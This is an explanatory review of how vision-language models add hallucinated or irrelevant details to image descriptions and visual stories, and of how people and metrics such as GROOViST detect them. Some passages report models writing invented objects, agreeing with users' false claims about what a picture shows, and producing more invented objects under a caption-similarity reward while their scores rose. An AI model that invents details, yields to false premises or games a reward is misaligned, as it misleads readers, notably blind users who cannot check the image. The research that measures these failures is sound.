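# Hallucinated and irrelevant details in text written from images, and how people find them by side-by-side comparison

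## Background: models that write about images, and details that do not belong

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts, answer questions about product labels, and turn holiday albums into stories. The output is usually fluent, even where it is wrong. It may mention a cup on an empty table, or describe the wallpaper when the reader needed to know who was in the room. To find such details, developers and researchers ask people to judge texts next to the images they describe, often two texts at a time. These judges work better if they know roughly how the text is produced and what counts as an error.

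### From image to text

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model (VLM) into an image encoder, a language model and a connection between them. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient, describes the same layout in most current large models.

A typical encoder first cuts a photograph into small squares. If each square is 16 by 16 pixels, a 640 by 480 photograph gives 1,200 squares. The encoder turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers), then adjusts each vector using all the others. In a photograph of a brown dog asleep on a red sofa, the vector for a square of fur ends up carrying some information about the sofa around it. Smaller squares preserve finer detail but need more computation, so designers choose a size that balances the two.

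The language model cannot use these vectors directly because they differ in size and kind from the vectors it uses for words. A small network, the projector, converts them into that format. Some designs, including the model in the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026), merge neighboring squares before this step. Merging in two-by-two blocks would reduce the 1,200 vectors to 300. Other designs keep the image vectors separate from the text and add layers to the language model so it can use them.

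In the common design the language model now has a single sequence to work from: the image vectors and the user's instruction, say "Describe this photo." Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the arrangement as ordinary language modeling in which some of the tokens happen to come from an image. From the sequence so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the calculation. If v stands for the image vectors and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the answer, and if the instruction is left out to keep the notation short, the probability of the whole text is

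p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v).

Every factor on the right depends on both the image and the text already written. After "A brown dog is sleeping on a red", the word "sofa" gets a high probability partly because of the red pixels and partly because of the eight words before it. The model's language prior is the expectation that comes from text patterns alone, and it is one source of invented details. The formula also shows that each token becomes input for all later tokens, whether or not it was right, and that nothing in this basic procedure compares the finished sentence with the photograph.

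### How much freedom the task allows

The same model can do several tasks, some of which leave more room than others for added details. Answering a question about an image leaves the least. "How many people are on the boat?" calls for a number, which a judge can check by counting. But the model may still invent an answer if the question is about something the picture does not show. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a case in which a user asked what was visible out of a window, and the model replied "A parking lot" although the picture gave no basis for an answer.

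A short caption is typically one sentence, while a detailed description is a paragraph or more. The descriptions in *DOCCI* (2024), which were written by people, average 135.9 words per image, compared with 11.3 for COCO, a widely used set of photographs with short captions. A judge has many more claims to check in a description twelve times as long, and more of them concern small things at the edge of the picture.

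The word "caption" causes some confusion. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) separates descriptions, which replace an image for somebody who cannot see it, from captions, which add information to an image the reader can see. For example, a newspaper caption might name two ministers shaking hands, because readers can already see two people in suits. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI researchers often ignore this distinction and use "caption" interchangeably with "alt text", the description that a web page stores with an image for screen-reading software to speak aloud. When a VLM receives only the picture, a request for a "caption" is in practice usually a request for a short description.

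A visual story, a narrative written from an ordered sequence of images, gives the writer the most freedom. Huang, Ferraro and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Storytelling*, collected three kinds of text for the same photographs: descriptions of each photo alone, descriptions of the photos in sequence, and stories. People described as "sitting next to each other" may be "having a good time" in a story. The second phrase adds something the photo doesn't record, but few readers would call it an error.

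Stories written from photos need some invention, since the narrator has to supply feelings, motives and the events between one photo and the next, but it is hard to state how much is acceptable. Yang and Jin (2024), in *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, accept imagination if it is reasonable given the image. If an image shows people dancing, a story can place them at a party but not at a funeral. If the pictures show a woman playing with her dog, the story can say she is proud of him, but it should not have her throw him a frisbee that appears in none of them. These examples are fairly clear, but the word "reasonable" leaves much to the individual judge.

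### Hallucinated details

A hallucinated detail is a detail in the text that the image contradicts or does not support. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) define hallucination in nearly the same words in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* The opposite quality is grounding, the degree to which the image supports the text. A true statement can still lack grounding. For example, the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, but a photograph of the tower does not show this. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that text about an image has to be faithful to that particular image as well as to general knowledge.

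Ji and colleagues divide the hallucinations this definition covers into two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. An *extrinsic* hallucination is a claim that nobody can confirm or refute from the source. Their example is a photograph of a chest of drawers with no mirror on it. A caption that puts a mirror on top is intrinsically wrong, because the photograph shows the top of the chest. A caption that mentions letters inside the drawers or a fan on the ceiling is extrinsic, because the photograph shows neither the inside of the drawers nor the ceiling. Plainer names for the two kinds are *contradicted* and *unverifiable*.

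Researchers disagree about how to treat unverifiable content. Ji and colleagues observe that it is sometimes true and can add helpful background, although most of the literature treats it with caution. Mickus and colleagues are stricter and tell their annotators to count a factual claim as a hallucination whenever they cannot verify it from the image. They exempt expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", which they consider good behavior in a model. The strict rule is practical for descriptions because a judge needs only the picture and does not have to guess whether there might really be letters in the drawers. Applied literally to a story, however, it would count the proud dog owner as a hallucination along with the frisbee. Whoever sets up a test therefore has to decide in advance how to treat unverifiable content and tell the judges.

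### Irrelevant details and omissions

An irrelevant detail is one that does not serve the purpose of the text, whether or not the image supports it. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a park photograph with a sculpture in the foreground and a gazebo behind it. "A freestanding, open, hexagonal gazebo with a dome-like roof" is a good start to a description if the photograph illustrates an encyclopedia article on gazebos. In the article on sculpture, the same words are still accurate but don't help the reader. In a similar example from *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024), blind and low-vision readers wanted to know about a bazaar when its picture came with news, and about the shirts on sale there when the picture came from a shop.

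Relevance depends on context outside the image, such as where the text will appear and who will read it. A judge who sees only the image and the text can check whether the image supports each detail, but can only guess whether the detail is relevant. *Tips and Tricks*, a page from the web standards consortium W3C, also bases alt text on purpose, recommending "the most concise description possible of the image's purpose".

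Kreiss and colleagues had participants rate the relevance and the irrelevance of the details in separate questions. This is sensible, because a long description can contain everything the reader needs but make it hard to find among irrelevant details.

An omission is something important in the image that the text leaves out. Mickus and colleagues exclude omissions from their definition of hallucination because they treat correctness and coverage as different questions. Ananthram and colleagues measure both, using two standard terms from information retrieval: *precision*, which falls when a text contains mistakes, and *recall*, which falls when it leaves things out. A writer can easily raise one by lowering the other. For example, the caption "A dog" has very little room for mistakes, but its recall is close to zero.

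Support and relevance are independent, so a detail can fall into any of four groups. Suppose an animal shelter publishes the photograph of the sleeping dog to find it a home. The dog has a short brown coat, a bare neck and a bandaged front paw. A lamp with a white shade stands beside the red sofa, and the picture shows nothing else.

| | Relevant to someone who may adopt the dog | Irrelevant to that person |
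|---|---|---|
| **The image supports it** | "The dog has a short brown coat." | "The lamp has a white shade." |
| **The image does not support it** | "The dog is wearing a collar." | "A teacup stands beside the lamp." |

Only the top left cell holds a detail that belongs in the text. A judge will probably overlook the lampshade if the instructions mention only accuracy. The teacup is both hallucinated and irrelevant, but it does less damage than the collar, which might make a reader think the dog already has an owner. Both the collar and the teacup contradict the picture. "The dog is four years old" would also go in the bottom left cell, as an unverifiable detail. The shelter may know it to be true, but the VLM could not have learned it from the photograph.

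The table classifies only what a text includes, so it has no cell for omissions such as the bandaged paw. Every sentence in a description could belong in the top left cell, and the description could still fail the reader by not mentioning the paw.

### Why the errors matter, and how people look for them

A sighted reader who has the photograph can notice that there is no teacup. The errors matter more when the text appears without the image, or when the reader cannot see it. The clearest case is blind and low-vision people, who cannot independently confirm an AI description. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) calls this problem a "verification asymmetry". The fluency of the prose does not help them spot errors either, and an error may be a single character. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) mentions medicine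 doses, where one digit separates 100 mg from 200 mg.

Irrelevant details and omissions also cause problems for these readers. Someone using a screen reader has to listen to a description of the lampshade before hearing about the dog, and someone who asks whether a path is clear may act on a description that left out the obstacle. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of automatic judges for this kind of assistance, therefore lists redundant output and omitted evidence as failures, along with errors of perception.

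People who can see the image therefore have to find the errors, and they have three main ways to do it. In a rating, a judge scores one text, for instance from one to five. In a side-by-side comparison, a judge sees the image with two texts about it and decides which is better or declares a tie. In span annotation, a judge marks the exact words that the image does not support, such as "wearing a collar" in the shelter's description.

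## How unsupported and irrelevant details get into the text

A VLM may write an unsupported word because it misread the image or because the text it had already written outweighed a correct reading. A judge who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which happened. To separate the causes, researchers change one input and hold the other fixed, or they alter something inside the model and check whether the error disappears. Most of these experiments concern objects that are not in the picture, because standard photo collections come with lists of objects that make such errors easy to count. Researchers know less about invented colors, actions and moods.

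### The language prior and familiar companions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied captioning systems of the time, which wrote one short sentence per photograph. Depending on the system, 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions named an object that was not in the photograph. To find out why, they compared the captions with the predictions of two simpler models, one that received only the picture and gave a probability for each of 80 kinds of object, and another that received only the preceding words and ranked the possible next ones.

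One system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture without a fork. The image model, given only the picture, predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model, given only the words, ranked "fork" first. The error therefore seems to come from learned patterns of wording.

The team then removed components from one captioning system, one at a time. The versions that invented more objects made errors resembling the language model's guesses, while those that invented fewer made errors closer to the image model's. In another system, errors resembled the language model's guesses early in training and the image model's later, which suggests that the system learned fluent wording before it learned to use the picture. These systems were far weaker than current VLMs, and an error can resemble a language model's guess without being caused by the language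 prior.

Many of the invented objects were things that commonly appear with something visible in the image or with a word already written. Descriptions of cat photographs included laptops that weren't there, and descriptions of dog photographs included chairs that weren't there. The word "kitchen" often came before an invented sink, and "sitting" before an invented dining table.

A small calculation shows how a prior can win against the picture. Suppose the next word will be either "fork" or "carrot". The text so far favors "fork" by 4 to 1, and the image counts 3 to 1 against it. Multiplying the two gives the combined odds:

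(4 / 1) × (1 / 3) = 4 / 3.

The probability of "fork" is 4 / (4 + 3), or about 57%. A program that always picks the most probable word writes "fork", although the image evidence favors the other word. The numbers are invented, and a real model does not keep two separate tallies. But the example shows that a model can use the image and still get the word wrong.

More recent studies test the prior by intervening on it. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, computed the word probabilities of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, with and without the picture. The two sets of probabilities were much closer together when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. For a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, the model gave "seven" whether or not it received the picture. The team then changed the score of each candidate word. In the simplest version of their method,

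new score = 2 × (score with the image) − (score without the image).

The method raises the scores of words that the picture makes more likely and leaves the scores of words that the picture doesn't affect unchanged. It raised accuracy on yes/no questions about objects by up to 6.45 percentage points for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct intervention. It identified components linked to hallucination by activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. Suppressing those components reduced object hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two points.

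Larger and newer models still depend on priors in some tasks. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) compares VLMs that estimate the size of objects in photographs with ChatGPT 5.5 working from text alone. The large VLMs did better than this baseline on one set of images, but not on a more varied set. But priors are often helpful, and *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that suppressing them can also remove useful inferences when the image is ambiguous.

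### Uncertain visual evidence

In the fork example, if the image had been clear enough to give 5 to 1 evidence against "fork", the odds of "fork" would have been 4 to 5, and the model would have written "carrot".

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, argue that research has paid too little attention to the visual side. They degraded the visual input of LLaVA-1.5 by adding noise, lowering the resolution or substituting a weaker image encoder. Average accuracy on yes/no questions about objects fell from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. A stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. Because they changed only the visual side, the results are good evidence that poor visual information causes errors, at least in short answers.

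Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, varied both causes. They generated 124 scenes, each containing one object that was unusual for the setting, and asked models whether it was there. Cropping the picture more tightly around the object made most models less likely to say it was absent. They then tested four sizes of one model family, InternVL2.5, combining three crops with four prompts that pushed the model increasingly hard towards "no". Errors fell with tighter crops at every level of pressure and rose with stronger pressure at every crop. The effects of the two causes therefore seem to add up, although this experiment measured missed objects, not invented ones.

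Ren and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the prior. They tested LLaVA-1.5's image encoder alone on the questions the full model had answered wrongly, and it gave the right answer 83% of the time. But this test provides little evidence about invented objects. The reported precision (83.7%) and recall (98.3%) imply that the object was present in about 82% of these cases, so always answering "yes" would have done almost as well. When the object was absent, the encoder was right only about one time in seven.

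An experiment at Kyoto University gives better evidence that a model can have the right information and still write the wrong word. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 write 500 descriptions, then showed it each picture again and asked whether each object it had mentioned was there. The model answered "no" for about 10% of the objects, and these answers tended to agree with separate object detectors. *FADE* (2026) traces a similar conflict inside a model. Across the wrong answers it analyzed, only ten in total, the parts of the model that gather information from the image still favored the right answer, while later processing pushed towards the wrong one.

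### Why errors come late in long texts

Sun and colleagues also examined 16,000 descriptions by InstructBLIP, another 2023 model, in which people had labeled the inaccurate passages. Most errors came late in the descriptions. Even in the one-sentence captions of 2018, invented objects appeared on average at the sixth word of nine.

Longer texts contain more errors partly because they contain more claims. Suppose each mention of an object is wrong 3% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that n mentions include at least one error is

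1 − 0.97ⁿ.

A text with 5 mentions has a 14% chance of containing a mistake, and a text with 20 mentions has a 46% chance. Longer texts therefore contain an error more often even when the model is equally reliable on each mention. This calculation does not explain why the twentieth mention should be less reliable than the first.

Many researchers look for the explanation in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes a new one. Each earlier token, whether from the image, the instruction or the answer, receives a weight, and the weights add up to one. As the answer grows, this total is divided among more tokens. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in several models the image's share falls as the text gets longer. Sun and colleagues fed a finished description back into LLaVA-1.5 without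 the picture and found that many words kept nearly the same probability. Words at the start of a sentence depended more on the image than those that followed, but this test used a single picture.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida built a detector on this idea. The Prelim Attention Score, which Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) present in *PAS*, adds up the attention that an object word pays to the model's own earlier output. A model computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, so the score is an average:

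score(k) = (1 / H) × Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(k, j).

Here H is the number of heads, k is the object word, j runs over the output tokens before it, and Aₕ(k, j) is the weight that head h gives to token j. A high score suggests that the word came from the text. In descriptions of everyday photographs by three older models, an invented object scored higher than a real one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Computing the score requires no second model and almost no extra computation. In *Seeing Or Guessing?*, Clark (2026) reports the laboratory's suggestion that the score could eventually support checks in medical imaging, which these tests did not cover.

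A later study, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), shows that the Los Alamos score depends heavily on a word's position in the text. Across six models, a rule that ignored both image and text and treated later words as more suspicious did almost as well as the score (79.7% against 81.2%). The score fell when the researchers deleted the sentences before an object, which moved the object earlier, but changed very little when they replaced those sentences with neutral filler, which kept the object roughly in place. They estimated that position explained about 98% of the fall in a larger LLaVA-1.5 model, where the score also worked nearly as well with a blank gray image in place of the photograph.

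Low attention to the image is a doubtful sign of hallucination for a similar reason. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found that models attended more to the image on average when naming real objects than invented ones, but only because real objects tend to come earlier in the text, where attention to the image is higher for all words. At the same position, attention was often as high or higher for invented objects. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced*, likewise treat unusual attention patterns as a symptom. In their account, the model keeps the visual information, but the language prior outweighs it. Attention probably still plays some causal part, since *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) reports fewer hallucinations after an intervention that increased attention to the image.

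Another explanation is that the model runs out of things it can recognize. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested this on three older models. In one experiment they cropped each picture to about a third of its area. In another they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes left the model with less to describe and moved the invented objects towards the start of the answer, which length alone cannot explain. They also gave each picture five different prompts, and most of the invented objects appeared in more than one answer. A checker who asks the model for a second description may therefore get the same mistake again.

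The order in which a model describes objects also affects where invented ones appear. Models usually begin with large, obvious objects and leave the small ones, which are harder to recognize, for later. When Chen and colleagues asked for the smallest and least visible objects first, invented objects appeared much earlier, and the Los Alamos score fell close to chance.

### Errors that lead to more errors

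A wrong word can also change what the model writes next. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by preventing a captioning system from naming absent objects and comparing the result with its normal caption. The two captions were identical up to the first invented object, and the words after it differed 47.3% of the time. In some captions, one invented object seemed to lead to another, such as a cat to a chair or a dog to a frisbee.

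The 47.3% figure shows that later words depend on an earlier wrong word, but a different correct word might also have changed the rest of the sentence. Sun and colleagues suggest that this "snowball effect" helps explain the errors late in long descriptions, although the positions of the errors alone cannot prove it.

If errors do cause one another, the independence assumption behind the 46% figure is false. At the same 3% average, fewer texts would contain errors, but each of those would contain more. After finding one error, such as a dog that isn't in the image, a checker should reread any details that depend on it, such as the dog's leash or owner.

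### False premises in the prompt

A user can also introduce the error by asking about an object that isn't in the image. The question "What color is the cup beside the lamp?" implies that there is a cup, which makes the answer more likely to mention one.

Wang and colleagues measured how much a false statement in the prompt can change a model's answer about a picture. Without changing the picture, they added a sentence before the question saying that the user suspected, believed or was certain that a visible object was absent. As the user's stated certainty increased, many open models more often denied that the object was there. The team also digitally removed an object typical of each scene and had the user claim, with the same varying certainty, that it was present. Several open models then more often said that they could see the missing object.

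Both kinds of error count toward a score on which 100 means no errors at any level of pressure. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 21.8, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger open model, scored 61.6. The closed models did better, with 81.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, 84.6 for GPT-5.2 and 91.5 for Gemini 3 Flash. The score includes errors under neutral wording, so it does not measure the effect of the premise alone. The questions also allowed only "yes" or "no", whereas a model asked for a description has more room both to correct the user and to elaborate on the mistake.

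### Training captions and rewards

During training, a model learns to give a high probability to each word of a human-written caption. If the caption of a news photograph names two ministers and the city where they met, training rewards the model for predicting the city even if nothing in the picture identifies it. A model trained on many such captions can learn to add plausible details that the picture doesn't show.

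Training on captions that mention things not visible in the image should teach a model to add such details, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared several training objectives and found that learning to write captions influenced object hallucination the most. Models trained on different caption collections also behaved differently, but the study did not separate such captions from the rest.

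Developers often tune a model further by rewarding its highest-scoring outputs. Dai and colleagues examined a reward for similarity to human captions. On photographs of unfamiliar kinds of objects, it raised the share of captions with an invented object from 21.2% to 32.1% for one model, VinVL Base, while the similarity score improved. A caption can match the human ones in most of its words, and a likely guess can raise its score more than an error lowers it. However, a stronger model made slightly fewer errors on familiar objects after the same tuning.

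That reward was for similarity, so its effect is not direct evidence about rewards for length, and the case against length rewards is an inference. If tuning favors long answers, perhaps because the people who compare them prefer more detail, the model will make more claims per picture, each of which could be wrong. But tuning can also make long answers more reliable. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) reports that a tuned version of LLaVA-NeXT had a lower hallucination rate at 80% of the maximum length than the original had at 40%.

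### Where irrelevant details come from

The simplest cause of irrelevant details is a prompt for detail with no stated purpose. Sun and colleagues used "Describe the image in detail", and the Los Alamos team used almost the same words, neither specifying a reader or a use. For the shelter's photograph, such a prompt doesn't indicate that the dog's bandaged paw matters more than the lampshade. A request to describe the dog for people who may adopt it would.

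Background facts come from the language model's training on text. Once a description names the Eiffel Tower, the model is likely to add the year it opened, whether or not the reader needs it.

Stock phrases can also make a model say more than it needs to. Sun and colleagues noticed that LLaVA-1.5 regularly opened with "This image features" and began a later paragraph with "In addition to". The second phrase requires another item, so the model may add something trivial or invent something when it has already covered everything important. Closing remarks about a "cozy and inviting atmosphere" probably have a similar origin, in sample answers that end with a general impression. Sun and colleagues observed the template but did not test what happens without it, so this explanation is less certain than the experimental findings on invented objects.

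### What to check first

The evidence best supports checking the late sentences of a long description first, because human labels and automatic counts both show more errors there. This order is less reliable for a close-up, a prompt that already describes the main objects, or a description that begins with small details, because errors then tend to come earlier. A sentence's position doesn't show whether it is wrong, so the checker still has to compare each claim with the picture.

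Descriptions can also include objects that often appear near the visible ones but aren't in the image, such as a chair near a dog or a fork near a plate. Rohrbach and colleagues found this pattern in older systems in 2018, with furniture alone accounting for 20% to 50% of the invented objects. Later experiments on language priors make the pattern likely in newer systems too. Another clue, from Zohrabi and colleagues, is that descriptions usually mention an invented object only once.

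Counts are worth checking when a familiar number could replace the real one, as with the six dwarfs. This one example does not show that counts are wrong more often than other details.

None of these experiments measured the error rate for written text in the picture, such as labels and signs. Such text is worth checking early because errors in it could cause harm, as when one wrong digit changes a medicine dose.

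## Why errors are harder to catch in a story about several images

A judge checks a description of one photograph by comparing each claim with that photograph. A story about five photographs requires more comparisons. Mistakes in a story are also harder to distinguish from good writing, since a narrator may add details that no photograph shows.

Much of the research on such stories uses VIST, the dataset that Huang and colleagues published with *Visual Storytelling*. They selected Flickr albums whose titles suggested an event worth telling, such as a graduation ceremony. Crowd workers arranged photos from these albums into sequences of five and wrote a story for each sequence, with one sentence per photo. Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle (2024) call VIST the first and most popular dataset for the task in *Not (yet) the whole story*. Researchers train models on its stories and also use them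 as the human standard in tests.

### How much people invent

*VIST-GPT* (Gado, Taliee and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a human-written story from VIST about a man called Steve, whose car is buried in snow. Neighbors help him dig, but they don't get the car out, and he has to cancel an appointment he had that day. A photograph can show a buried car and men with shovels, but not an appointment. The crowd worker presumably didn't know the man and made up the appointment, which improves the story by giving the digging a purpose.

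*Visual Writing Prompts* (Hong, Sayeed and colleagues, 2023) measured how common such additions are in 25 human-written stories from VIST. A program picked out the events (roughly, the verbs) and their arguments (the people, things and places involved), and the researchers labeled each one by hand. They labeled it "grounded" if the corresponding image shows it, "inferred" if the image doesn't show it but a reader can work it out from the other images or the earlier text, and "hallucinated" if neither applies.

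Of the 84 events, 45% were grounded, 46% inferred and 8% hallucinated. For the 196 arguments, the shares were 54%, 33% and 14%. A judge who marks everything that the accompanying picture doesn't show would mark more than half of the events in ordinary stories written by people. The three labels suit stories better than a plain "supported or not", but they still require a lot of judgment. Most people would accept the inference that the neighbors felt sorry for Steve, but the claim that he was late for work is harder to label.

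### Support from a different image

A story may open with "They were getting ready to go to the circus" although the circus first appears in the third photo. This example comes from *GROOViST* (Surikuchi, Pezzelle and Fernández, 2023), a paper about measuring how well images support a story. A judge who checks each sentence only against its own photo would wrongly mark "the circus" as an error. But if the judge accepts support from any photo, they would miss the error when a sentence puts the circus tent in the wrong scene.

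Checking every photo also takes longer. The well-supported VIST stories that Surikuchi and colleagues examined typically had one noun phrase for every four or five words. VIST stories average about 58 words, so each has about 13 noun phrases. Comparing each phrase with its own photo takes about 13 comparisons, and comparing each with all five photos takes about 65.

To measure how scattered the support is, the team defined the temporal misalignment of a sentence:

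t(sentence) = (matches between its noun phrases and the other images) / (number of its noun phrases).

The misalignment T of a story is the average of t over its sentences. The sentence "The bride cut the cake" has two noun phrases. If the bride appears in three of the other photos and the cake in one, t = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Here the bride counts three times, once for each photo. This seems to be how the paper counts too, because its values run up to 1.53 and could not exceed 1 if each phrase counted only once.

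Of 100 human stories from VIST that five people had rated for grounding, 18% were highly misaligned, which the researchers defined as a T of at least 1. That 18% may include stories that mention everything in the right place, because a bride who is in all five photos raises T even though she is also in the photo that goes with her sentence. The figure is better evidence that the support for a phrase is often spread over several images, so a judge needs to see the whole sequence while reading.

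### Keeping track of the characters

In a description of one photo, "she" is correct if the photo shows a woman. In a story about several photos, "she" must also refer to the same woman as in the earlier sentences. The judge must work out who that is and then decide whether the person in the new photo is the same woman, who may be wearing a different coat and seen from behind.

The 4,178 stories in *StoryReasoning Dataset* (Oliveira and de Matos, 2025), which a VLM wrote from sequences of film images, refer to characters by pronoun 46% of the time, and 52% of the characters appear in at least two images. Oliveira and de Matos matched people across images by face, or by general appearance when the face wasn't visible. They acknowledge that the method can mix up people who look alike, such as twins.

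VIST is a poor source for studying these errors because the photos in a sequence often show different people. Hong and colleagues cite a visit to a shopping mall in which nobody appears twice and nothing develops. They built Visual Writing Prompts as an alternative, with 1,965 sequences of five to ten images from 122 films. They gave each writer the names and cropped pictures of up to five main characters, and collected about 12,000 stories.

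When the team labeled 25 of these stories the same way as the VIST stories, only 0.3% of the events and 2.0% of the arguments were hallucinated. Pictures with a plot and known characters probably help writers stay close to what they see. But the project also selected its writers and had reviewers check that the stories fitted the images, which may partly explain the low rates.

The same paper gives examples of model errors from a sequence in which robbers approach a driver in a parking garage. TAPM, a model from 2021, began its story with a train, an error that is easy to catch. A version given extra information about the characters introduced a man called Greyson and continued "they were looking for a suspect", although the story had mentioned nobody else. A judge who checks only whether the objects are in the pictures would miss this second error.

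### Gaps between images, and plots that fill them

Narrators often fill the gap between two photos with a cause, for example that the guests went indoors because it had started to rain. A picture of people indoors fits this explanation and many others.

*LogicGaze* (Driscoll, Christoforos and Davis, 2026) tests whether models can tell supported causal steps from unsupported ones. Each item has an antecedent, a reaction and a consequence. The test includes steps that fit the image or video and false ones that should sound just as plausible but involve something it doesn't show. A model has to choose the one sequence that fits, write a sequence of its own, or reject sequences that don't fit. The design is sensible because a model that relies on plausible wording alone should do badly.

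The paper's examples are weaker than its design. A VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the steps for 40,000 video clips and about 5,000 photos, and people checked a tenth of them. One antecedent for a photo is "The chair groans", but a photo can't record sound. One false step describes a dog levitating, which a model could reject without watching the video. The abstract reports significant weaknesses in current VLMs, but the result tables cover only text-based question answering, not the three visual tasks. The design is therefore useful, but the paper provides little evidence about how often models invent causes.

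A coherent plot can also hide a wrong reading of the pictures. Gado and colleagues compare several stories written from photos of two friends doing tricks in a skate park. GLAC Net, a model from 2018, set its story in a ski resort. In it, a man is excited about his first day of skiing, is careful not to go too fast, and goes home after a long ride. The sentences fit together because they share one mistake, much like the snowball effect in long descriptions, so a reader without the photos would have no reason to doubt the story.

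Anyone with the photos at hand would notice if a story mentioned snow that wasn't in them. A story about a birthday party that got wrong which child's birthday it was would be harder to catch, because the cake, the candles and the guests would all be in the photos. Judges probably read a smooth story less critically than a list of separate claims, though none of these papers tested this.

*Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares human and model stories from Visual Writing Prompts on several measures of coherence. The models' stories resembled one another and differed systematically from the human ones. The differences were often slight on any single measure but became clearer when the researchers considered the measures together. These differences are in coherence, and a coherent story can still describe the images incorrectly.

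### Why a reference story cannot settle the matter

For some tasks, such as translation, a judge can compare a model's text with a reference text by a person. This works badly for visual stories because two people who look at the same photos write different ones. Hong and colleagues measured the overlap between stories about the same sequence with the Jaccard similarity,

J(A, B) = (words in both A and B) / (words in A or B or both).

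The average overlap for verbs in VIST stories was 0.063, meaning that only about one in sixteen of the different verbs two writers used appeared in both stories. The overlap was 0.184 for main characters and 0.055 for arguments. The figures for Visual Writing Prompts were only slightly higher.

A detail that appears in a model's story but not in the reference is very weak evidence of an error. Matching the reference doesn't prove that a detail is accurate either, because the human writer may have invented it. If the reference gives Steve an appointment that the photos don't show, a model that learned to do the same would match the reference but still have no support from the photos. Older automatic measures such as METEOR and CIDEr score a text by the words it shares with references, and both papers by Surikuchi's Amsterdam group point out that these scores agree poorly with human judgments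 of stories.

### How GROOViST scores a story

GROOViST needs no reference story. It compares the text with all the images in five steps.

1. A language tool extracts the noun phrases, such as "parking lot" or "silly faces".
2. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match, compares each phrase with regions of every image. Each phrase keeps its highest score, whichever image it comes from.
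3. The program compares this score with a threshold, which is the average for all noun phrases in the dataset. A phrase at or above the threshold keeps its score. A phrase below it gets a negative value equal to the shortfall.
4. The program multiplies the result by a rating of how concrete the words are, so that "church" counts for more than "time".
5. It adds up the results and divides by the number of noun phrases.

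If sₖ is the best match for phrase k, wₖ its concreteness, θ the threshold and n the number of phrases, then

G = (1 / n) × Σₖ wₖ g(sₖ),

where g(s) = s if s is at least θ, and g(s) = −(θ − s) otherwise.

Suppose a short text about a woman's dog has three noun phrases, and the threshold is 0.25. "The dog" matches at 0.30 and has a concreteness of 5, so it contributes 1.50. "A great time" matches at 0.22 with a concreteness of 2 and contributes −0.06. "A frisbee", which is in none of the photos, matches at 0.20 with a concreteness of 5 and contributes −0.25. The score is 1.19 / 3, or about 0.40. Without the frisbee it would be 1.44 / 2 = 0.72.

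These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how a hallucinated object affects the measure. Most of the drop comes from dividing by three instead of two, and the penalty itself subtracts only 0.08. In a story with 13 noun phrases, one hallucinated frisbee would change the average much less. A negative contribution doesn't prove that a phrase is wrong. Because the threshold is an average, some phrases will fall below it even if every story in the dataset is accurate.

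Surikuchi and colleagues tested GROOViST by pairing image sequences with stories about other sequences. It correctly gave the original stories higher scores. An earlier measure, RoViST-VG, gave the mismatched VIST stories higher scores than the original ones, and so did GROOViST when the researchers removed the penalty in step 3. CLIPScore, which compares each sentence only with its own image, agreed with the human ratings better than GROOViST on the well-aligned stories but worse on the highly misaligned ones.

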